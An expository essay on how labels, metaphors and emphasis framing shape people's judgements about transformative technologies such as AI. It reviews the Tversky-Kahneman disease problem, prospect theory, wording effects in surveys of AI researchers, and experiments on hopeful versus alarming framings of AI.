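# How words and framing shape reasoning about transformative technologies

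## Frames, terms and metaphors: the claims to be tested

Framing means presenting a subject so that some of its features stand out and others go unnoticed. Scholars across the social sciences study it but have never agreed on a definition, as de Vreese and Lecheler point out in *Framing Theory*. People who argue about new technologies, above all artificial intelligence, have also taken up the idea. Many of them hold that the words a community uses for a technology determine what that community can think about it. This view combines several claims that differ considerably in strength and in how they could be tested.

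### One technology, three descriptions

Take an invented product. A company engineers soil bacteria that draw nitrogen from the air and feed it to wheat. Farmers who use them spend a third less on fertiliser. The company tried the bacteria in 100 fields: in 90 they stayed inside the field, and in 10 they spread to neighbouring land. Nobody knows how to get them out of the soil again. Three people describe the product:

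- "Living fertiliser cuts a farm's fertiliser bill by a third. In 90 of 100 trial fields it stayed inside the field."
- "Living fertiliser cuts a farm's fertiliser bill by a third. In 10 of 100 trial fields it spread beyond the field."
- "Engineered soil bacteria are settlers. Once they have moved in, nobody can send them home."

A label is a name for a technology. "Living fertiliser" and "engineered soil bacteria" refer to the same organisms, but their connotations differ because the first brings to mind a garden shed and the second a laboratory.

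"Settlers" is a metaphor because it describes one thing, the target (here the bacteria), in terms of another, the source (human colonists). The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 comparisons people have drawn for AI, distinguishes metaphor from analogy, a comparison meant to explain or predict something. It then uses the two words more or less interchangeably, on the grounds that people seem to process both similarly.

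A frame is the whole selection of what a description includes, leaves out and makes prominent. *Framing* (Entman 1993) defines framing as selecting aspects of reality and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news, in which foreign civil wars were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, the rebels were condemned as aggressors, and the remedy was to support the other side. The "settlers" description works in a similar way on a small scale. Its omissions matter too, because it leaves out the fact that the bacteria save farmers money.

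A framing effect is a difference in judgement or choice caused by how something is presented. If readers of the first description approve of the product more than readers of the second, the effect is one of equivalence framing, because 90 fields out of 100 without spread and 10 with it are the same fact. In emphasis framing, one description might stress the fertiliser bill and another the impossibility of recall, which are different facts, both true. If readers of the first and third descriptions disagreed, nobody could tell why, because the label, the emphasis and the metaphor all differ. McLeod, Choung and colleagues (2022) point out in *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm* that a frame can sit in different units of a text, so an experimenter has to decide which unit to alter. Entman cautions that finding a frame in newspapers does not establish that it influenced their readers.

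### What makes a technology transformative

Consultancies, governments and researchers all call AI "transformative", often without saying what they mean. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) tries to define the word. Its core requirement is practically irreversible change, meaning change in the course of human life that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources it has. Electricity qualifies because trying to remove it now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people.

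Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone then distinguish three levels by how broad and how extreme the change is. Nuclear weapons are the model for "narrowly transformative" technology because they permanently changed warfare but affected most of daily life much less. Electricity and the internal combustion engine, which affected nearly everything, are the model for "transformative" without a qualifier. "Radically transformative" technology would match the agricultural or industrial revolution, and they see no clear evidence that any invention has ever done that alone.

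The middle level is close to what economists call a general-purpose technology, which *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes as one that is used broadly across industries, improves continuously and strongly complements other innovations. The top level is close to the definition of transformative AI that Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2016, which requires a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), forecasters often use a measurable version of that definition, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive labour. So two people can agree that AI will be transformative while one has in mind something like the electric motor and the other something like the invention of farming.

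Wording could plausibly matter more for transformative technologies than for something like bus fares, because people who ride the bus every day can check a slogan against their own experience. Entman expects a frame to affect people who have taken in one interpretation and know little about the alternatives, which describes most of the public when a technology is new. *From tools to thieves* (2025) notes that people often struggle to put their views of AI into words, particularly when they have little experience of it, which is why the researchers studied people's metaphors. Many people have now used a chatbot, but nobody has lived with the far more powerful systems that much of the policy argument is about.

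Informed people also disagree about how much is at stake. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers what may follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities in all areas. It leaves open both a radical change to the economy, science and politics and a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. With disagreement this wide, the agreed facts rule out very few descriptions of the technology.

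The vocabulary for AI is still developing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* counts 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI systems. *Regulating AI* (2026) reports that some US state committee reports on AI don't define it, and that many rely on inconsistent metaphors instead. Legislators who choose terms this early face the Collingridge dilemma. They must choose before they understand a technology's effects, and a poor choice is hard to change once it is in law. For example, US export controls in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" by a speed threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade.

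All this gives us reason to suspect that wording affects how people reason about transformative technologies, but it doesn't show that it does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disagrees about at least one label, calling the debate over whether current systems amount to AGI a growing distraction. If people are easy to sway because they are inexperienced, the effect of wording should also shrink as they get to know the technology.

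### Six claims

The claims below are about how strongly words influence thought, and they run from the weakest influence to the strongest. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the last.

1. Equivalent wording changes choices. People who receive the same facts in two logically equivalent forms choose differently, as readers of the first two descriptions of the bacteria might. This would be an odd way to behave, since nothing in the facts justifies the difference, but it implies nothing about what people are able to think. The claim fails if large groups choose alike under both wordings.

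2. Emphasis changes opinions. One group reads about the fertiliser bill, another about the impossibility of recall, and they come to different views of the product. Such a shift can be quite sensible, because each group has received a different reason. It would count against the claim if the two groups' opinions stayed together even though each had read about a different side of the matter.

3. Metaphors lead to conclusions. People carry over what they know about the source and infer things about the target that the stated facts do not contain: settlers displace whoever was there before, so the bacteria will too. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes something similar in law, where the European Union's AI Act treats AI in some places as a product and elsewhere as infrastructure or as an intermediary, with different duties in each case. The evidence would go against this claim if readers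 of rival metaphors recommended the same policies. Outside an experiment the causation is hard to establish, because a person who already fears the bacteria is the one most likely to call them settlers.

4. Labels carry judgements. Here a name is enough, with no comparison spelled out and the rest of the description held fixed. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) makes the case for AI: when researchers give a common word a technical meaning instead of coining a new term, its older connotations come along and shape expectations about responsibility, capability and risk. If people rate the risks and benefits of a technology the same under two different names, the claim is wrong for those names.

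5. Missing words leave blind spots. A community with a conceptual gap, that is, no shared term for something that matters to it, overlooks the thing or reasons badly about it. According to *Mind The Gap* (2026), policymakers who want to describe what an AI system does have only one vocabulary ready to hand, the one for human and animal behaviour. The same work says that regulators would find it costly to insist on more precise language, and a cost is a much milder thing than an inability. What would tell against the claim is people who lack the term but notice the thing, describe it in a phrase and act on it as readily as people who have the term.

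6. Dominant frames go unnoticed. Most participants in a debate use the same frame and do not see that it is one. The Institute for Law & AI speaks of a "foundational metaphor" when a comparison has sunk so deep into policy that people may no longer recognise it as a comparison. Entman observes that once a term has wide acceptance, a speaker who uses another risks losing credibility or being misunderstood. But that speaker may see the frame perfectly well and keep quiet about it. If participants can readily name the frame and state an alternative when somebody asks them, the claim fails.

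Writers often combine these claims. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026), on the metaphors people use for generative AI, credits metaphors with "enormous, often unnoticed, power over thought and action". This combines claim 3, about metaphors and conclusions, with claim 6, about frames that escape notice. An experiment in which a metaphor swayed its readers would support claim 3 but would not test whether they noticed its influence.

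### Survey experiments, effect sizes and null results

People who say "living fertiliser" in ordinary life probably already like the product, so comparing their opinions with other people's cannot isolate the effect of the name. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to one of two versions of a survey that differ only in the wording being tested. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, so any difference in their answers reflects the wording plus some random noise.

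EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on politics, lists several ways in which the method can miss a real effect. The change of wording may be too slight, or respondents may skim. They may also have seen the same message many times before the survey, so that even the comparison group has already been exposed to it. Researchers call this pretreatment, and it is an obvious worry with a subject as widely discussed as AI. An effect found in a survey also may not appear outside it.

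The method suits claims 1 to 4, where a researcher can easily swap one wording for another. Researchers can't randomly assign communities to go without a word for ten years, so claim 5, about missing words, and claim 6, about unnoticed frames, depend more on indirect evidence, such as comparisons between languages or the history of a debate.

An effect size states how large a difference is. The commonest measure for two groups is Cohen's *d*:

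*d* = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers scatter around their average, and "pooled" means it combines the scatter in both groups. If support for the bacteria, on a scale from 0 to 100, averages 60 among readers of one description and 55 among readers of another, with a pooled standard deviation of 25, then *d* is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2. If the answers also follow a bell curve, a random reader from the first group has about a 56 per cent chance of being more favourable than a random reader from the second. If the groups did not differ, that chance would be 50 per cent.

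By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these benchmarks arbitrary and prefers to compare an effect with others in the same literature. An intervention that reliably reduced suicides with a *d* of only 0.1 would be well worth having. He also warns that averages over many studies can be too high because of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive findings.

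Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when the wording has no effect. Non-significant results need more careful interpretation than they usually get, because they can mean either that the wording has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. Dienes (2014) argues in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* that the result alone cannot show which.

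One remedy is a large sample. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a true effect of a given size, and the usual minimum is 80 per cent. A researcher needs about 390 people in each group to reach that level for a *d* of 0.2, and nearly 1,600 for a *d* of 0.1. With 50 in each group, a study would miss a true effect of 0.2 about five times in six. To calculate the sample size, the researcher must specify the smallest effect that would matter, which Dienes thinks may be the hardest thing to derive from a theory.

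The other remedy is a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

A Bayes factor above 3 conventionally counts as substantial evidence for an effect, and one below 1/3 as substantial evidence for its absence. Values in between are inconclusive. In the bacteria example, a theory might predict that one description raises support by about five points, with smaller gains more likely than larger ones. Suppose two studies test this theory and both find a difference of exactly zero. With 50 people in each group, the Bayes factor is about 0.7, which is hardly any evidence either way. With 1,000 in each group, it is about 0.2, which is substantial evidence against the theory. Inconclusive null results seem to be common. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about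 intervention effectiveness in addictions research* re-examined 55 non-significant effects and found that 11 supported the absence of an effect, while 42 had Bayes factors between 1/3 and 3.

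## Same facts, different wording, different choice

The claim that equivalent wording changes choices is the weakest of the six and the easiest to test cleanly. Decision researchers hold that a person should rank the same options in the same order however the options are worded, a principle they call description invariance. Switching between equivalent descriptions, such as 90 fields without spread and 10 with it, should not change the ranking. If A and C are one option in two wordings, and B and D are another, then anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

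### The disease problem

The best-known violation comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They gave short classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, which experts expected to kill 600 people, and choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read how many people each programme would save, and another read how many would die.

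| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble | Chose sure | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" (152 students) | A: 200 people saved | B: 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| "Die" (155 students) | C: 400 people die | D: 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so A and C have the same outcome, and so do B and D. Under invariance, about the same share of each group should have chosen the sure programme. The share fell by 50 percentage points, so the wording determined the choice of at least about half of the students. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

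Other researchers have since repeated the problem many times. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in a register of replications, lists a 2021 study that reproduced the effect with both real and invented diseases. The Many Labs project, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, reran 13 findings from psychology and consistently reproduced 10. Results differed little between laboratory and online participants, or between the United States and other countries. In *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, Kühberger (2023) reports that the project obtained a *d* of 0.60 for the disease problem. He adds that publication bias cannot have inflated this figure, because the project counted every result it collected.

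The largest data set in Kühberger's review, covering more than 100,000 people in 49 countries, gives an effect of 0.61 on Cohen's *h*, a scale for comparing two percentages. Tversky and Kahneman's original percentages come to about 1.05, so the effect has held up at a little over half its original size. In an older analysis of more than 40 studies, 63 per cent chose the sure programme under the "saved" wording and 41 per cent under the "die" wording, a net shift of about one person in five. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) showed both wordings to the same people, and a similar share, about 20 per cent, changed their choice.

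Studies of other kinds of equivalent wording have found less consistent effects. The two descriptions of the bacteria are an example of attribute framing, in which people judge something described by either a favorable percentage or the equivalent unfavorable one. Kühberger knows of only one meta-analysis on it, covering 25 studies of food. Positive wording greatly improved attitudes (*d* = 0.82) but barely changed what people intended to do (*d* = 0.05). Someone who reads about 90 contained fields might therefore think better of the bacteria without being more likely to buy them. Health campaigns often choose between stressing the benefits of acting and the disadvantages of not acting, and the average effect of that choice is only about 0.10.

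### How prospect theory explains the reversal

Kahneman and Tversky had published an explanation, prospect theory, two years before the disease problem. Under this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss counts for a little less than the one before. The word "saved" puts the reference point at 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" puts it at no deaths, so every victim is a loss.

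Tversky and Kahneman later gave the value function *v* a precise form, with typical values that they estimated from people's choices:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains

*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses

The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, because people tend to give too much weight to small ones and too little to moderate and large ones. The reversal appears even without that adjustment:

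- "Saved", sure programme: 200^0.88 ≈ 106
- "Saved", gamble: 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93
- "Die", sure programme: −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439
- "Die", gamble: 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −418

Under the "saved" wording, the sure programme scores higher, 106 to 93. Under the "die" wording, the gamble scores higher, because −418 is less bad than −439. The exponent causes this reversal. If it were 1, the two programmes would tie under either wording. People often attribute the whole effect to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which the factor of 2.25 expresses. But that factor doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies both options in the "die" wording equally.

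The theory fits less well in detail. Taken literally, it predicts that everyone in one group will choose A and everyone in the other will choose D, yet about a quarter of the students in each group did otherwise. Kühberger complains that it includes no account of how much variation to expect. The majority also doesn't always switch sides. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested 1,697 American adults on four problems of this type, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wording, the gamble's share of choices rose from 23.8 per cent when outcomes were described as gains to 47.5 per cent when they were described as losses. That is a large shift, but people were about evenly split on the losses, where the theory predicts a preference for the gamble.

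### Is the effect irrational?

Many researchers have treated the disease problem as proof that people choose irrationally. The argument has six steps:

1. A and C are the same option, and so are B and D.
2. The choice of wording tells the reader nothing else that bears on the decision.
3. A rational person has a complete ranking: of any two options, they prefer one or value both exactly equally.
4. So a rational person, unless exactly indifferent, makes the same choice under both wordings.
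5. Many people do not.
6. So many people choose irrationally.

Step 5 is the experimental finding, and the critics accept it. They dispute the assumptions.

A and C are the same option only if "200 people" means "exactly 200 people", as Mandel (2015) points out in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*. In ordinary speech, a number often means "at least" that many. In one of his experiments, people chose between programmes for 600 people at risk in a war zone and then reported how they had understood the number in the sure option. It meant "at least" to 64 per cent of them, "exactly" to 30 per cent and "at most" to 6 per cent. Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so someone who reads the options that way can sensibly choose the sure programme in the first wording and the gamble in the second. The framing effect appeared only among people who read the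 number as "at least".

This result is less decisive than it looks, because participants were not randomly assigned a reading and reported theirs only after choosing. Some may have picked the reading that suited their choice. Those who read the number as exact were also a minority of the sample, and a real effect is easy to miss in a small group.

A more direct test is to add the word "exactly" to the options. When Mandel did so, the gap between the two wordings shrank from 32 percentage points to 16, but with only about 38 people in each group, the reduction was not statistically significant. In *Exactly* (2013), Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the procedure with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a classroom version for years. Among his latest 250 students, 63 per cent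 chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25 per cent chose it when it was described as letting 400 die.

The sure options are also incomplete, since A leaves out the 400 who die and C leaves out the 200 who live. Several small studies, including Mandel's, found that the effect disappeared when the text gave both numbers ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"). DeKay tested this with 477 people, while most earlier studies had used fewer than 100, and the share choosing the gamble still rose from 25.0 to 34.9 per cent. So incomplete descriptions seem to produce more than half of the usual effect. In DeKay's best-fitting model, the remaining ten points or so come from phrases such as "400 people will not be saved", which people seem to find less grim than "no people will be saved".

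A speaker's choice of words can be a clue to what the speaker knows or thinks, which Sher and McKenzie call information leakage. The wording in an experiment gives no such clue, because researchers assign it at random. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full cup of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then set "a half-empty cup" on the edge of the table. People tended to pick the cup that had started full. Others, asked to report a research team's record, were more likely to give its number of successes if the team was strong than if it was weak. A listener who thinks better of a team with "30 successes out of 50" than of one with "20 failures out of 50" is therefore drawing a reasonable inference about what the speaker thinks.

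McKenzie and colleagues also describe evidence that such inferences can produce the framing effect. People valued a basketball player more if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%", and the "made" wording led people to guess that a typical player scores less often. The researchers then gave these guesses to a new group, along with the player's record stated both ways. The new group showed a similar difference in ratings, although its members all saw both wordings. The effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess, but the wording of a medical result swayed them as much as anyone else.

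By this reasoning, someone who hears that the bacteria stayed put in 90 fields out of 100 may reasonably conclude that 90 is a good score for such a product. The wording is weaker evidence when it comes from the company selling the bacteria, which would quote the 90 whether or not it was a good score. Leakage does not yet explain the disease problem. Both programmes in that problem are described with the same wording, so the word "saved" would have to be evidence that the sure programme in particular is better, and McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has established this.

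McKenzie and colleagues doubt that a rational person must have a complete ranking of options. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind. Offered the hat or $15, they have no preference, and they still have none if the offer rises to $15.50. Someone exactly indifferent between the hat and $15 would take the $15.50. When neither option is better, a person whose choice changes with the wording has not made a worse choice either time.

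Values can conflict as well as be vague. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez gives the example of Agamemnon, the king in Greek tragedy who can see sacrificing his daughter Iphigenia as obeying the goddess Artemis or as murdering his child. Bermúdez argues that it can be rational to value an act differently under two descriptions, even when you know it is the same act, because each description brings out a different reason. That is plausible for Agamemnon, but, as Kühberger remarks, it is harder to see what separate reasons "70 per cent success" and "30 per cent failure" could bring out. Bermúdez himself does not explain simple choices like the disease problem this way. Someone could still argue that the "saved" wording draws attention to making sure that some people live, and the "die" wording to the chance that everyone lives.

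The best reply to this defence is that the underlying habit, caution about gains and boldness about losses, can cost a person money. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000

Seventy-three per cent of people took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. Only 3 per cent chose it. When another 86 people were shown the combined odds and amounts, all of them took the better pair. In a version with small real stakes, 60 per cent still chose the worse pair. Vague or conflicting values cannot justify that choice,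 because nobody prefers $10 less. McKenzie and colleagues accept that such choices are errors, though they doubt that these combinations often arise so neatly outside the laboratory.

Kahneman and Tversky also appealed to the participants' own views. They wrote that participants wished to give consistent answers and were puzzled to find that they had not, but offered only anecdotes as evidence. In a 1993 study, among people who had just answered the disease problem inconsistently, 69 per cent in one experiment and 47 per cent in another agreed that the two versions deserved the same answer. McKenzie and colleagues presented participants with arguments for and against invariance, which barely changed their views.

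So the case for calling these reversals irrational is weaker than usually stated, at least for a single choice. Tversky and Kahneman made it less forcefully than some later writers. They wrote that such reversals are not "necessarily irrational", because looking for other ways to describe a problem takes effort. Claim 1 holds whether or not the reversals are irrational, because it requires only that equivalent wording change what people choose, as it does in the disease problem.

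### When AI researchers forecast the future of AI

The students in these experiments knew nothing about the disease beyond the description they were given. Experts might be harder to sway. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The team randomly varied the wording of many questions, partly to see how much it affected the answers.

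For one question, 1,714 researchers forecast when unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" ("high-level machine intelligence"). For another, 774 forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation ("full automation of labor"). Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

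The gap appeared in more than one survey. The first round, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents and produced a forecast of 122 years until full automation.

| Survey round | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

These dates record what researchers believed at the time. Only 15 per cent of those invited replied in 2023, and they may differ from the people who did not, which makes the dates less reliable as predictions. This matters less when comparing wordings, because the people who answered each version came from the same pool.

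The researchers placed full automation about 70 years after high-level machine intelligence, an order that seems impossible. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

But unlike "200 saved" and "400 die", the two questions are not equivalent, and Grace and colleagues list several other differences between them. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after respondents had been asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also have pictured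 physical work only when they read about occupations, or have answered about adoption despite the instructions. As with the first and third descriptions of the bacteria, too many things changed at once to tell how much of the gap comes from the choice between "tasks" and "occupations".

A second comparison in the same survey is much cleaner, because both versions defined the milestone identically and asked for points on the same curve of probability against time. Some respondents stated in how many years the chance of a milestone would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Others stated how likely it was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, respondents who gave years put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Earlier rounds had shown a difference in the same direction. A 2019 survey of machine-learning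 researchers, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports, also asked the question both ways. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The date of 2047 therefore combines a forecast near 2040 with another near 2057.

The explanations from the disease problem may apply here too. Respondents offered 10, 20 and 50 years could have taken the options as a hint that half a century is a sensible span to consider. Or they may have had no exact curve to report, much as the buyer of the hat has no exact price. The basketball experiment suggests why expertise did not protect them from the effect of wording. Knowledgeable fans resisted it because they knew how well players usually shoot, but AI researchers have no record of past cases in which machines overtook people at everything.

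Smaller inconsistencies appeared in the questions about human extinction. Researchers gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 when asked how likely future AI advances were to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. When asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, they gave a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 19.4. Loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause this outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The difference in means is slight, a *d* of about 0.13, but the 2022 round showed the same pattern. Estimates from the public can vary far more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was put. The estimates were much lower when the question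 included example odds for other rare events. Those examples gave people new information, so the versions of this question were not equivalent either.

One change of wording made no detectable difference. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and one version of the question added work on bias in AI models to the list of examples. The effect was −0.03 across 1,329 answers. If the two groups were about equal in size, the survey had about a 95% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2, so the result is evidence against an effect that large. Perhaps the researchers had already made up their minds about safety research, whereas most of them had to work out an answer on the spot when asked for a date or a probability.

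## Choosing which side of a technology to talk about

In disputes over technology, the sides tend to emphasize different facts and seldom just word the same fact differently. This is called emphasis framing, and claim 2 is that it changes opinions.

Choosing which side of a technology to talk about can change all four parts of a frame in Entman's sense (problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy), even when every statement is true. If the problem is disease and the cause is a shortage of good diagnostic tools, the people who build medical AI deserve praise and the remedy is to fund them. If the problem is machines that nobody can control and the cause is companies in a hurry, the same people look reckless and the remedy is to restrain them.

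### How an opinion can change while beliefs stay the same

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman explain emphasis framing with a weighting model. A person has several considerations about a technology. Each has a value *v*, which is how good or bad the person thinks it is, and a weight *w*, which is how much it counts when they form an opinion. The weights add up to 1.

*attitude* = *w*₁ × *v*₁ + *w*₂ × *v*₂ + …

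Suppose a reader rates the saving on fertiliser at +4 and the danger of spread at −3. One article dwells on the saving and another on the danger:

- saving prominent: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−3) = +1.9
- danger prominent: 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (−3) = −0.9

The reader supports the bacteria after one article and opposes them after the other, even though their views of the saving and the danger haven't changed. The opinion turns negative once the weight on the saving drops below 3/7, or about 0.43. A reader who rates the danger at only −0.5 would support the bacteria after either article (+2.65 and +0.85). With weights like these, emphasis reverses the opinions only of people who see both a substantial benefit and a substantial danger.

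New information, unlike emphasis, changes the values or adds a consideration. If a trial found that the bacteria die out within two years, the reader might revise the danger from −3 to −1, and would then like the product better whatever the weights. Of course people change their opinions when they learn something, so claim 2 is interesting only if emphasis alone can change them too. Experimenters find the two effects hard to separate, because some readers will first learn of a danger from the article that emphasizes it.

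### Hopeful and alarming texts about AI

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment on AI that comes closest to changing only the emphasis. In March 2020, 1,936 American adults read a short definition of AI. Some read nothing more. Others also read that "some say" AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame), or that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame), or both. Each frame was a single sentence that reported opinions and contained no data.

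Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the alarming one, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations (*d* = 0.17). People who read only the definition averaged 2.50, which was not significantly different from either group. But with about 480 people in each group, the study had at best a one-in-three chance of detecting a true *d* of 0.1, so it doesn't rule out a small effect of either sentence compared with the definition alone.

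Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures beside the text. Pictures alone made no detectable difference, but they seemed to reinforce a sentence that matched them. Support was highest (2.70) when the hopeful sentence appeared with pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, and lowest (2.22) when the alarming one appeared with pictures of the villains from the Terminator and Avengers films. These were the highest and lowest of 16 groups of roughly 120 people each, so chance probably widened the gap.

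The sentences may have had a weaker effect because many participants must have already encountered both ideas (pretreatment). In a national survey by Brewer and others, Americans brought up both frames themselves, and their use of technology news predicted whether they did.

The journal Science Communication published an experiment in 2025 that used much longer texts. In May 2024, about 1,700 Americans read a mock news article of just over 400 words. One version described how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education, and the other described the harm it would do in the same areas. A control group of 1,330 read only a definition. The hopeful article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and the alarming one lowered it by 0.67. The alarming article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and slightly reduced faith in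 science. The hopeful one had no detectable effect on either.

These effects are larger than those of the single sentences, but emphasis may not be the reason. The articles made claims that some readers had probably not heard, and they changed what people expected AI to do to jobs, schools and hospitals. In the weighting model, those are changes in values. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. The 0.91-point gap between the two articles is therefore more reliable than either article's comparison with the control group.

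Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested information at least as much as emphasis. Their 2,142 American participants read a hopeful text, an alarming one or none. The hopeful text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050. The alarming text said that putting AI into every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses in a year. Few people know such figures. Readers of either text rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment than those who read neither, which suggests that the texts raised points they had not considered.

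Brodeur and colleagues asked participants to rate AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The average was 8.5 without a text. The hopeful text raised it by 20.5 points, and the alarming one lowered it by 29.4. Opinions on policy moved less. On a scale of the same length, the alarming text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points, and the hopeful text lowered it by 4.2, though the decrease was not statistically significant. Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling was the exception, rising by 15.4 points after the hopeful text, which was about buildings and so bore directly on the subsidy. Attributing a text to a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference.

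The largest of these experiments on hopes and fears falls somewhere between framing and information. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. Some read a speech by a fictitious politician about automation and AI. The speeches contained forecasts and promises but no data. The pessimistic one is close to a complete frame in Entman's sense: jobs will disappear and wages will fall, the advance of AI is the cause, "tech tycoons" will take the benefits, and the government should protect workers. But a reader who believes the forecast also gains a new belief, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of emphasis either.

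Without a speech, 64 per cent of people wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic speech raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic speech about productivity and new jobs lowered it by 2.6. Support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies rose a little after any speech, including the optimistic one, perhaps simply because the speeches raised the subject. The pessimistic speech did not detectably change people's willingness to sign a petition, while the optimistic one reduced it by 3 points.

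In the experiments with longer texts, talk of danger usually changed people's general view of AI more than talk of benefits did, but the subsidy result showed the opposite pattern. The evidence for a general rule is weak because the hopeful and alarming texts differed in strength and in relevance to each question.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

One long-running dispute about AI is over which of its risks to emphasize. Some people stress that AI could one day destroy humanity, and others stress the harm it does already, such as making biased decisions and spreading misinformation. The distraction hypothesis is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a call in a Nature editorial to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a Washington Post article in which critics complained of an obsession with one kind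 of catastrophe.

A person can become more worried about two different risks of AI at once. The weighting model can make distraction look inevitable, because if the weights add up to 1, any weight that goes to extinction has to come from somewhere else. But those weights apply within a single overall opinion of AI, and a person's worries about separate risks don't have to add up to a fixed total.

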